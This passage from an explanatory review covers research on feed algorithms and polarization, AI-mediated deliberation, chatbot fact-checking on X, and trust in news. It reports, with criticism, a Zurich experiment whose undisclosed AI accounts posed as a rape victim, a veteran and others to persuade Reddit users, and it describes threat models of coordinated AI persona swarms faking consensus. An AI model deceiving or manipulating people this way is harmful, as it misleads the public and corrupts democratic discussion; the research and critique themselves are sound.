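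Their criticism applies most directly to the findings on what people saw. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures reduced the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the difference without them would have been about 22 percent (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). The algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but nearly half of the measured difference would have come from temporary settings. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures were in force for only part of the experiment. False claims about the election may also have surged at the same time, in which case the measures had a larger effect than 24 percent.

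It is less clear how the criticism affects the findings on attitudes. The measures made the two feeds differ more in untrustworthy content, which should have made any effect of that content easier to detect. However, if Facebook's normal ranking polarizes people and the measures temporarily stopped it from doing so, the experiment would have missed the harm. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that replacing the usual algorithm with something other than a chronological feed might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues raise a different objection, which concerns the feed that the chronological one was compared with.

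### Removing particular kinds of content

Other experiments from the 2020 project removed or reduced one kind of content at a time. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* describes one in which Facebook users stopped seeing reshared posts. They saw far less political news and reacted to fewer posts, but did not become noticeably more or less polarized. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists another, in which showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources did not reduce polarization either.

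*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports a study of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in which researchers removed political ads for six weeks before the election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, participation or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential ads had targeted the party's own supporters, and many asked for money, so there was little persuasive advertising to remove.

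The project's most recent experiment concerned untrustworthy sources, meaning those that Meta's fact-checking partners had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, found that such sources supplied 1.1 percent of the content seen by the median Facebook user and 0.1 percent on Instagram. But 23 percent of Facebook accounts received nearly 80 percent of that content on Facebook. The researchers then removed these sources' posts for about half of nearly 16,000 consenting users over three months. Exposure fell by about 70 percent, but none of the ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, polarization and trust in media, changed detectably on either platform.

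Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, explains the limits of this result in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The emergency measures had already reduced untrustworthy content in the control group's feeds, which left a smaller difference to detect. The estimates were also less precise for the heaviest consumers than for users overall.

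The definition of untrustworthy sources is also narrow, covering only those that the fact-checkers caught at least twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged content. Posts of that kind stayed in both groups' feeds, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

### Switching the algorithm on

Switching an algorithm off might have no effect if its earlier influence persists. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others. In summer 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned active American users to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

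About three quarters of these people had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The table shows the results in percent, separately for people who started on each feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
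| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed ended up more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological one. The differences were 4.7 percentage points on policy priorities (interval 0.7 to 8.7), 5.5 on the Trump investigations (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 on Ukraine's president (1.8 to 13.0). Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). This is about a third of the effect of the single openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, though the questions were different.

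Neither party identification nor affective polarization, the gap in warmth toward the two parties, changed detectably. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. Among 3,759 people, the estimated effect on the combined measure was 0.02 standard deviations. The reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so the test was precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the 0.12 shift from switching the algorithm on.

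### Why the effect might persist

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people follow accounts that the algorithm shows them. Once someone follows a conservative activist, that activist's posts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them.

The researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, to see what the algorithm promoted. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts were more common in both, but their share rose only from 32.0 percent in the chronological feed to 33.0 percent in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent, while the share from news organizations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent.

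These differences don't necessarily mean that X decided to promote conservatives. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. The same kind of ranking could favor the left in another country or period.

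There is some direct evidence that people followed accounts they were shown. People who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Their chronological feeds then contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts (9.0 percentage points, interval 2.6 to 15.5). People who switched the algorithm off were as likely to follow conservative accounts as people who kept it on.

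The table also fits this explanation, since after seven weeks people who had switched to the algorithmic feed gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. But the experiment didn't directly test whether the algorithm's effect persists, because nobody switched it on and then off again. New follows probably don't account for the whole shift, since the increase in following conservative accounts was only about half the size of the change in views of Ukraine's president. Reading the recommended posts may itself have changed some people's opinions.

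People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently to the algorithm. The 1,206 participants who started on that feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. The group was also too small to compare subgroups reliably. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, which is consistent with Zaller's view that people more readily accept messages that fit their outlook.

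The experiment tested X in 2023, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump and more than two years before the company released the code for its Grok-based ranking. It shows that a feed algorithm can shift political opinions over several weeks, but not how strongly or in which direction X's current algorithm shifts them.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Gauthier and colleagues used the feeds X already offered. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues built their own version of the feed with a browser extension that reordered posts before they appeared on the screen. This let them change where one type of content appeared without the platform's cooperation.

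A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. If a post expressed at least four, the system treated it as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6 percent of participants' feeds at the start. All participants were Democrats or Republicans, and the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics.

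The experiment ran during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with their normal feeds, 727 people entered a test that moved hostile posts lower in the feed, and 529 entered a test that added more hostile posts. Each test had its own control group. Seven days later, the researchers measured warmth toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change to the feed | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Effect on warmth toward the other party |
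|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91 percent | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) |
| Hostile posts added | +23 percent | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |

Surprisingly, a 23 percent increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91 percent reduction. The added posts matched the user's own politics and came from other participants' feeds, so they may have been unusually effective. Chance could also explain the similar sizes, since both intervals come close to zero. The opposite directions of the two effects make it more likely that hostile posts affect users' feelings, but the experiment doesn't establish how many posts that takes.

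People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, and people shown more hostile posts reported more. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in the survey taken the day after the feed changes ended. That survey was too early to show how long the change in warmth lasted.

About three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience on X, so most were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Moving hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. An engagement-based algorithm may still promote hostile posts because political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, although hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones.

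### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X. They held a competition for ranking methods that might improve political discussion, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they compared the five methods with the platforms' normal ranking. The analysis includes 9,386 people.

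| Method | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
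| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected people in both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views | −0.044 SD |

Across all five methods, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale. Part of this reduction came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer toward the other. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree change with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the latter figure measures only warmth toward the other party.

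Each method was estimated to reduce polarization, which makes the small average effect more credible. The differences between methods are less certain. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down had a statistically significant effect, while only moving constructive posts up did not, but the difference between the two methods was not significant.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the study included only those who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, so it probably didn't create the effect, but people who keep such an extension for months may respond differently from other users.

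The new rankings reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. A platform can therefore reduce polarization without losing much of its users' time. However, people reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings, which both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experience.

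Participants' feelings toward the other party improved, but the researchers found no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy toward the other party or well-being. News knowledge did not improve detectably either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. Changing their phone feeds too might have had a larger effect. But these participants did at least 30 percent of their social media browsing on a desktop, so the treatment reached more of their browsing than it would for most people.

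### Recommendations on YouTube

Watching a video on YouTube changes which videos the site recommends next, so someone with a slight preference for one side could end up in a filter bubble, where almost everything they see supports it. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments on it with nearly 9,000 people. They recommended real YouTube videos, giving some participants a balanced selection and others a slanted one. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on policy attitudes.

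This design separates the effect of recommendations from the effect of people's own preferences, which is hard to do in ordinary use. But participants used the site only briefly, and Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones. Months of slanted recommendations could have effects that don't appear in a short session, especially if people subscribe to channels they find that way.

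*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether YouTube's real recommendations lead to more partisan viewing. It used automated accounts that first copied real people's viewing histories. Some then followed only the recommendations, while others kept copying what the people had watched. The accounts that followed only the recommendations watched less partisan content on average, so people's own choices seem to account for much of the partisan content they watch. Because the accounts were bots, the experiment measured exposure to partisan content but not its effect on people's opinions.

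### How null and positive results can both be right

The experiments changed feeds in different ways. A chronological feed alters the amount of political, uncivil and untrustworthy content at once, while Piccardi and colleagues altered only hostile posts. Removing sources that make up about 1 percent of a feed is also a much smaller change than moving nearly all hostile posts out of sight when they make up a tenth of the feed. Hostile posts could therefore worsen feelings toward the other party even if a chronological feed has no overall effect on those feelings.

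Some effects are also too small for most experiments to detect. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on had no effect on their combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization, but the p-value implies an interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations. That interval includes an effect the size of the 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found, so the two results do not conflict statistically, though they concern different changes to the feed.

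The 2020 experiments switched off the algorithm for three months, but most of the Facebook and Instagram users in them had already spent years with it, so the results could not show what it had done when they first joined. If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, quitting a platform should have more effect than switching off its algorithm, because quitting also removes those accounts' posts. The evidence on this is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced polarization. In 2020, people who left Facebook for six weeks before the election reported slightly less support for Trump, but the difference did not meet the researchers' preregistered standard for significance.

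Experiments run with a platform and independent experiments have different weaknesses. Meta could give researchers large samples and precise records of what people saw, but it controlled the system they were studying and changed it midway. Researchers who use a browser extension don't need the platform's permission, but they reach fewer people and usually can't study phone use. In both cases, the platform can change its algorithm without telling anyone.

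In all these experiments, most other people's feeds stayed the same. Changing every user's feed could also alter what friends share and what politicians and journalists post to get attention. Stray and colleagues expect these responses to increase the benefits of better ranking. An algorithm that rewards hostile posts could encourage people to write more of them. Researchers cannot measure this feedback by comparing individual users, so they have to estimate it with models.

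## AI taking part in political discussions between people

Besides ranking posts, AI systems take part in political discussions in three main roles. As mediators, they help people who disagree to understand each other or agree on a shared text. As hidden participants, they argue under false identities. As referees, they check disputed claims when someone in a public thread asks them to.

### Drafting statements that a group can endorse

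The most thoroughly tested mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had small groups of people in the UK use it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The groups usually had five members, and each question took about 15 minutes:

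1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model used the opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and showed the group the most successful drafts.
5. The participants ranked these drafts themselves and privately wrote criticisms of the winner.
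6. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group ranked those too.

In the simulated election, every member's predicted ranking counts equally. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that adding up scores for how much each person liked a draft could instead let people gain influence by exaggerating. They also report that the election step did the most to make the statements popular.

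The 2024 team compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and were offered a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. The AI's statements were also about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

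The discussions left groups less divided. The gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five discussions. The gap didn't change when group members read each other's opinions without mediation. However, groups that preferred the human mediator's statement converged to a similar degree, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

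Opinions also shifted in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. After the discussions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that groups shifted more when the AI's summaries of their views leaned to one side, so a slant in the AI is a less likely cause. But no comparison group discussed the same questions without the AI, so it is unclear whether the AI or the discussion itself caused the shifts.

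### Whether an agreed text hides minority views

People reading an agreed statement may not realize how many members disagreed with it, or why. A more basic objection is that deliberation should not aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus is not the goal of discussion. The 2024 team replies that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement without sharing every view in it.

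Tessler and colleagues tested whether the system neglected minorities by placing each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the proposal. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the criticisms. Participants' own views still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

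This measures how far a statement leans to each side, but not which reasons it includes. A statement could lean exactly as far as it should and still leave out the minority's main argument.

Ordinary language models seem to do worse at representing minority positions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarize them. The summaries consistently underrepresented minority positions. Another model, trained on people's ratings, scored the summaries. Its scores correlated only moderately with human judgments (about 0.48), so they are better evidence of a general pattern than of a fault in any particular summary.

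The two results are compatible. The Habermas Machine chooses drafts by predicting every member's reaction, and members can object to what it writes. A model that summarizes hundreds of comments in one step has neither check. Dissenters are also harder to overlook in a group of five, where two dissenters are 40 percent. The 2024 team thinks its method could work with hundreds of people, but tested it only on small groups.

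### Mediation in real deliberations

Automated moderation is already common in some organized deliberations. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. The platform hosts video discussions, usually among 8 to 15 people, without a human moderator. Its software manages the speaking queue and the agenda and privately encourages quiet members to speak. It can also suggest arguments that the group has hardly discussed, which gives it a small influence over what people say.

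Gelauff and colleagues report a randomized trial in Finland that compared this platform with video calls and in-person meetings led by human moderators. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. A 2026 study of an audio-only version in Nepal found mostly the same result. These results suggest that software can replace a neutral moderator without greatly changing the outcome. However, the platform has no chatbot that speaks to the group, so the studies don't show what effect a more active AI would have.

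Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested a more active role for AI in a student assembly of 19 people on campus sustainability. Their tool listened to the conversation and generated comments from the point of view of absent people with a stake in the issue. Participants said the comments raised perspectives they had not considered, but that some were too general. They also worried about relying on AI to imagine what other people think. The AI could misrepresent an absent group, and nobody from that group would be there to correct it.

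Using AI may also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. If those people stay away, the assembly is less representative from the start.

### Suggesting kinder wording

AI can also help during an argument between two people. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested three ways to rephrase every other message before it was sent. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could send a suggestion,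 edit it or keep the original. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

The assistant mainly benefited the user's chat partner. When it made at least one suggestion, partners rated conversation quality about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. Their willingness to respect opponents' views in general was also about 2.5 points higher, or about 6 points higher in chats that reached the full planned length. The 6-point estimate is less certain because only 44 percent of participants were in full-length chats. People who used the assistant did not find their conversations better, but they also became more respectful of opponents.

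As the researchers intended, the assistant did not change participants' positions on gun laws more than an ordinary chat did. Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again almost three months later and found no lasting effect. The assistant might therefore have to be used in most political conversations to make a lasting difference.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the covert Reddit trial mentioned earlier from November 2024 to March 2025. They posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members. People who post an opinion there award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, even partly.

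*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short write-up, describes three versions of the system. The first received only the post. The second also received the post author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their past activity. The third was trained on comments that had earned deltas. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one version, which wrote 16 drafts. A model then picked the best one, and one of the team's accounts posted it.

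| Source of the comment | Comments that earned a delta, percent | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18 | 13 to 25 |
| AI with the post only | 17 | 12 to 23 |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9 | 5 to 14 |
| Human users | 3 | 2 to 3 |

The personal details made little or no difference, as in most larger experiments on personalization. The comparison with human users is much weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to people and AI. Human users chose which posts to answer, and the AI answered only posts that did not require knowledge of events after 2023. This restriction may have excluded the current controversies on which people are hardest to persuade.

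The results also cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because the researchers dropped posts that later disappeared. If users who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the results would overstate how persuasive the AI was. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8 percent, which is still well above the human rate but less than half the rate for the two best versions. Deltas also don't show how far someone's view moved or whether the change lasted.

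Some of the comments' success may have come from false claims about who was writing them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. In 43 percent, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a veteran or an immigrant. Sixty-five percent used personal experience as a source of authority. The write-up does not separate the effect of these inventions from that of the arguments.

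The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum's members had not consented, and its moderators learned of the study only after it ended. The team had also used people's posting histories to guess sensitive facts about them. According to the write-up, a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, yet one account posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

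The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject's importance justified it. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team's paper was withdrawn from view. Other researchers therefore cannot examine a full account of the methods, and few would want to repeat the experiment.

### Coordinated AI personas

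The Zurich accounts worked separately. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about large groups of AI accounts that work together. They define a swarm as accounts that keep the same identities over time, remember past interactions, and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. These accounts also adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

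Their main concern is false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to have reached it independently. If one operator controls a hundred accounts that all praise a policy, readers may mistake one opinion for a hundred. Older networks of fake accounts tried this too, but they often posted nearly identical messages at the same times, which made them easier to catch. A swarm could give each account its own style and schedule, test many messages and keep the ones that work, or harass a journalist from what looks like a crowd of unconnected people.

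Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. Their best-studied example of a real influence operation is Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove some of the limits on such operations, but cheaper content would not by itself bring a larger audience.

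They also cite the Pravda network, but it doesn't meet the definition of a swarm because its websites only republish articles and don't join conversations or adapt to replies. The Zurich accounts did join conversations, but they don't meet the definition either, because a researcher reviewed their comments and the accounts nearly always posted only once in a thread.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, likewise describes swarms in October 2026 as a plausible development whose full capabilities are still emerging. The absence of a clear case is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a successful swarm would be hard to recognize. According to the Zurich team, members of r/ChangeMyView never raised the possibility that AI had written the team's comments.

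### Chatbots as referees in public threads

On X, anyone can tag Grok in a reply and ask whether a post is true. According to the publication Indicator, "@grok is this true" was the most common message to the chatbot in its first six months on the platform. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot, for fact-checks between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots on X.

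*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports a higher share. Requests to verify something made up 17.8 percent of its sample of 169,137 exchanges in many languages from spring 2025, though the two teams used different methods to identify such requests. Thirty-eight percent of the exchanges touched on politics, far more than in private conversations with Claude, probably because people ask Grok questions while reading arguments on X.

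X users often ask Grok to check posts that it then calls true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied fact-check requests from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51 percent true. X's main correction system, Community Notes, cannot be used to confirm that a post is accurate. Volunteers write and rate the notes, but X displays only those that call a post misleading. Of all the posts that users questioned, 3.3 percent had a displayed note.

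Grok's verdicts may be wrong, so the 51 percent figure does not measure how many posts were true. Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers, and Wack and Warren report figures from a newer version of that study.

| Comparison | Verdicts that agreed, percent |
|---|---|
| Grok and fact-checkers, 100 posts | 54.5 |
| Perplexity and fact-checkers, 100 posts | 57.7 |
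| Fact-checkers with each other, 100 posts | 64.0 |
| Grok 3 and fact-checkers, newer version, 188 posts | 57.9 |
| Fact-checkers with each other, newer version, 188 posts | 59.3 |

Professional fact-checkers disagreed with each other on more than a third of the posts, so no chatbot could match all of them. Compared with a second fact-checker, Grok did somewhat worse in the first comparison and about as well in the second. It may do worse during breaking news, when there is little reliable material to search. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties during a conflict that produced large amounts of AI-generated footage and recycled videos.

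Users also have trouble checking the verdicts. Wack and Warren found that only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those from Perplexity. Outside the experiment, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. If each side consults a different chatbot, fact-checks may not settle many disagreements. The two chatbots agreed on only 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6 percent one rated the post true and the other false.

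Partisans may still accept an AI's correction of their own side. An article on the LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated feed. It concludes that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce their engagement with misinformation from other Republicans.

Most of Grok's verdicts reach few people other than the person who asked. In data that Bobek and colleagues collected, the median reply had 44 views and no likes. People typically asked Grok to verify a post about six hours after it appeared, and Grok usually answered within three minutes. Community Notes that users rated helpful took longer, a median of 21 hours, but X displays them on the post itself, where every later reader can see them.

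### Tone, diversity and volume

The rephrasing experiment provides the clearest evidence on tone. Messages sent with the assistant's help contained more acknowledgment and positive emotion than people's first drafts, and covered the same topics. AI participants can also make a discussion more combative. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the Zurich comments were more adversarial than human comments on the same forum, even though the forum requires everyone who replies directly to a post to challenge it.

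It is less clear how using a chatbot to settle disputes affects the tone of a discussion. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares replies to 50 corrections that used Grok with replies to 50 that people wrote themselves. People may attack a correction less when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a stranger, but the sample is small, and people who call on Grok may differ from those who argue in their own words. Public threads also attract people who want to provoke the chatbot. *@GrokSet* (2026), an analysis of more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok, concludes that such provocation exposes weaknesses in Grok's safeguards.

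Schroeder and colleagues worry that AI accounts will make discussion less diverse by drowning out independent voices, and that people who suspect others of being bots will retreat into private groups or listen only to celebrities and established brands. No study described here measures whether this is happening. The narrower finding that AI summaries underrepresent minorities comes from organized consultations, not open discussion.

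*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied software that detects AI-written text to 223,775 comments in 149 Reddit communities. After ChatGPT's release, comments flagged as AI-written did not increase more in communities where people seek information, where they might be most likely, than in other communities. The comparison would miss an equal rise in both, and the main detector could reliably recognize comments from only one model, GPT-4o. The study also did not focus on political forums.

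AI may be reducing the work that people put into correcting each other. Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou which found that, in the three months after Grok arrived on X, the numbers of Community Notes requested, notes written and ratings all fell below their earlier trend. Other changes on the platform could have contributed, since the study compared activity only with a projection from the previous three months. AI also now writes some of the notes, and its share of the notes rated helpful rose from about 11 percent in December 2025 to about 18 percent in early January 2026.

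## Experiments on trust in news and government

People who learn that AI can produce convincing comments and photographs may start to doubt genuine ones too. Doubt is useful when it makes people more discerning, so that they believe fewer false stories but just as many true ones. If they believe less of everything, they have become more cynical and may end up worse informed.

Suppose someone sees 100 posts, 95 true and 5 false. At first they believe 80 percent of the true posts and 40 percent of the false ones.

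| Reader | True posts believed | False posts believed | Wrong judgments per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 40% | 19 + 2 = 21 |
| More discerning | 80% | 20% | 19 + 1 = 20 |
| More cynical | 60% | 20% | 38 + 1 = 39 |

The cynical reader avoids one false post but rejects 19 more true ones. These proportions are realistic, since *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* (Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that disinformation makes up 1 to 6 percent of what the average person reads and watches in the United States and Europe. A survey question about trust in general cannot distinguish the two kinds of change, because both readers believe fewer posts than before.

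### A newspaper's quiz on AI images

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested what happens when readers discover how hard it is to recognize AI images. They worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, which employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people took one of two randomly assigned online quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The other asked in which countries real pictures had been taken.

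People who took the AI quiz got 28 percent of the answers right, barely more than the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. Afterwards, they were 0.3 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation than people who took the other quiz, and their trust in news outlets and platforms was 0.1 standard deviations lower.

Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by only 0.02 points, from about 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3. Trust in the public broadcasters, the tabloid Bild, X, Instagram and TikTok also fell, by roughly 0.05 SD each. Because the decline was so broad, readers' answers look more like general doubt than better discernment.

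However, among about 6,000 participants with browsing records, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 percent more often over the next three days. The increase came from people who were already heavy readers, and it was no longer detectable after the first five days. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was just over 1 percentage point higher in the AI quiz group. The quiz cut cancellations by about a third, but so few people canceled that this amounts to fewer than 40 subscriptions among roughly 3,000 people.

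### Why demand can rise when trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain these results with a model in which readers want accurate information and every source makes some errors. A source's unreliability is the variance of its errors, or how widely its reports scatter around the truth. AI fakes increase this variance by Δ for an ordinary source. A trustworthy outlet can check material before publishing it, so its variance rises by only α × Δ, where α is between 0 and 1.

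Suppose a newspaper starts with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with 3. If Δ is 4 and α is one quarter, the newspaper's variance rises to 2 and the feed's to 7. The newspaper has become less reliable, so a reader is right to trust it a little less. But its advantage over the feed has grown from 2 to 5, so the reader also has more reason to use it. This result depends on the newspaper being good enough at catching fakes. If α were close to 1, the newspaper would deteriorate almost as much as the feed, and demand for it could fall.

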